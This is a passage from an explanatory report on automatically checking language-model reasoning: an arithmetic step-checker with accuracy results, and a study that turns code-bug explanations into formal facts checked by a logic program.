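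| Model | Accuracy without the checker | Accuracy with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text to get this improvement. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers in which the checker found a fault, and hardly changed among the others. But some of the gain may come from the word "Wait", which begins the checker's note. Tsui found that adding this word after an error can make a model correct it. The study compared only checked and unchecked solutions. Inserting the same kind of note at random would show how much of the gain comes from the check itself.

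The checker would be a poor judge of finished answers. It found a fault in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It also flagged at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only about 38% of that model's unchecked answers were wrong. Even if it flagged 72% of the wrong ones, it must also have flagged about 40% of the correct ones. Some of those flags may be real slips that the model later fixed, and others may be false alarms, because the checker ignores the assumptions in the problem (√(x²) = x, for example, holds only if x isn't negative). A false alarm does little harm here, since the model only rechecks one line, but it would do more harm if it blocked a correct program.

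The checker also can't detect a wrong premise, a bad strategy or an error in ordinary prose, so a capable reviewer model would still have to catch these. Suppose a problem asks for the area of a circle with a diameter of 6, and the model mistakes the diameter for the radius. It writes π × 6² = 36π. The checker passes this because the equation is true, but the correct area is 9π.

The most accurate of these three models gained the most, although the benefit might shrink at the frontier because stronger models make fewer basic arithmetic mistakes. Elimelech and colleagues found the largest gains on problems the models solved only some of the time. To benefit, a model has to be able to repair a step after the checker flags it.

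### Turning an explanation of code into facts and rules

Explanations of code are harder to check mechanically because they are mostly prose. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) have a language model translate the explanation into short formal statements, then use a logic program to test whether the conclusion follows from them.

Their main test concerned variables that a program uses before giving them a value. An explanation of such a bug has to establish that a variable has no value at one point, that its contents pass to another point, and that the program uses them there. If the model's statements include this complete chain, the logic program confirms the explanation. If a link is missing, it returns "don't know", which isn't a rejection.

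The researchers used 20 real bugs from Google's internal projects, which an automatic tool had already detected. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The logic program confirmed only 18 of the 88, mainly because the model often left out statements when translating the explanations. When the researchers repeated the translation five times and pooled the statements, the program confirmed 36 explanations, covering 13 of the 20 bugs.

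None of the confirmed explanations was invalid, so a confirmation was much more informative than a typical model's approval. But the test included only 12 invalid explanations, so the true chance of confirming an invalid one could still be as high as about a quarter. The agent also knew from the start that a bug existed and where the program had failed, so its task was different from finding an unknown bug.

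The confirmation is also limited because the system never compares the translated statements with the code. Sistla and colleagues describe a loop that reads a character from a piece of text before checking whether the position is inside the text. In several runs, Gemini wrongly stated that the check came first and that the code was therefore safe. If a model translated that claim into a formal statement, the logic program would treat it as a fact. The researchers suggest that program-analysis tools could compare the statements with the code, but they leave this to future work. Hu and colleagues' tool, VERA, does compare some kinds of statement with the code.

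A second test asked whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The agent got 8 of 20 questions wrong, and the formal check caught 6 of those errors. In one case, two programs differed only in that one called a function named "has_value" and the other called "IsEmpty". Gemini assumed from the names that the functions were opposites, and kept making mistakes about the programs even after it received the functions' definitions. A formal check can help here because function names have no built-in meaning in a logic program, so the program must state explicitly what each function does.

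A check that confirms few explanations can still save money if it runs first. In the test on uninitialised variables, it would have confirmed 36 of the 100 explanations and left 64, including all 12 invalid ones, for a person or a strong reviewer. A team that treated "don't know" as a rejection would have discarded 52 valid explanations.
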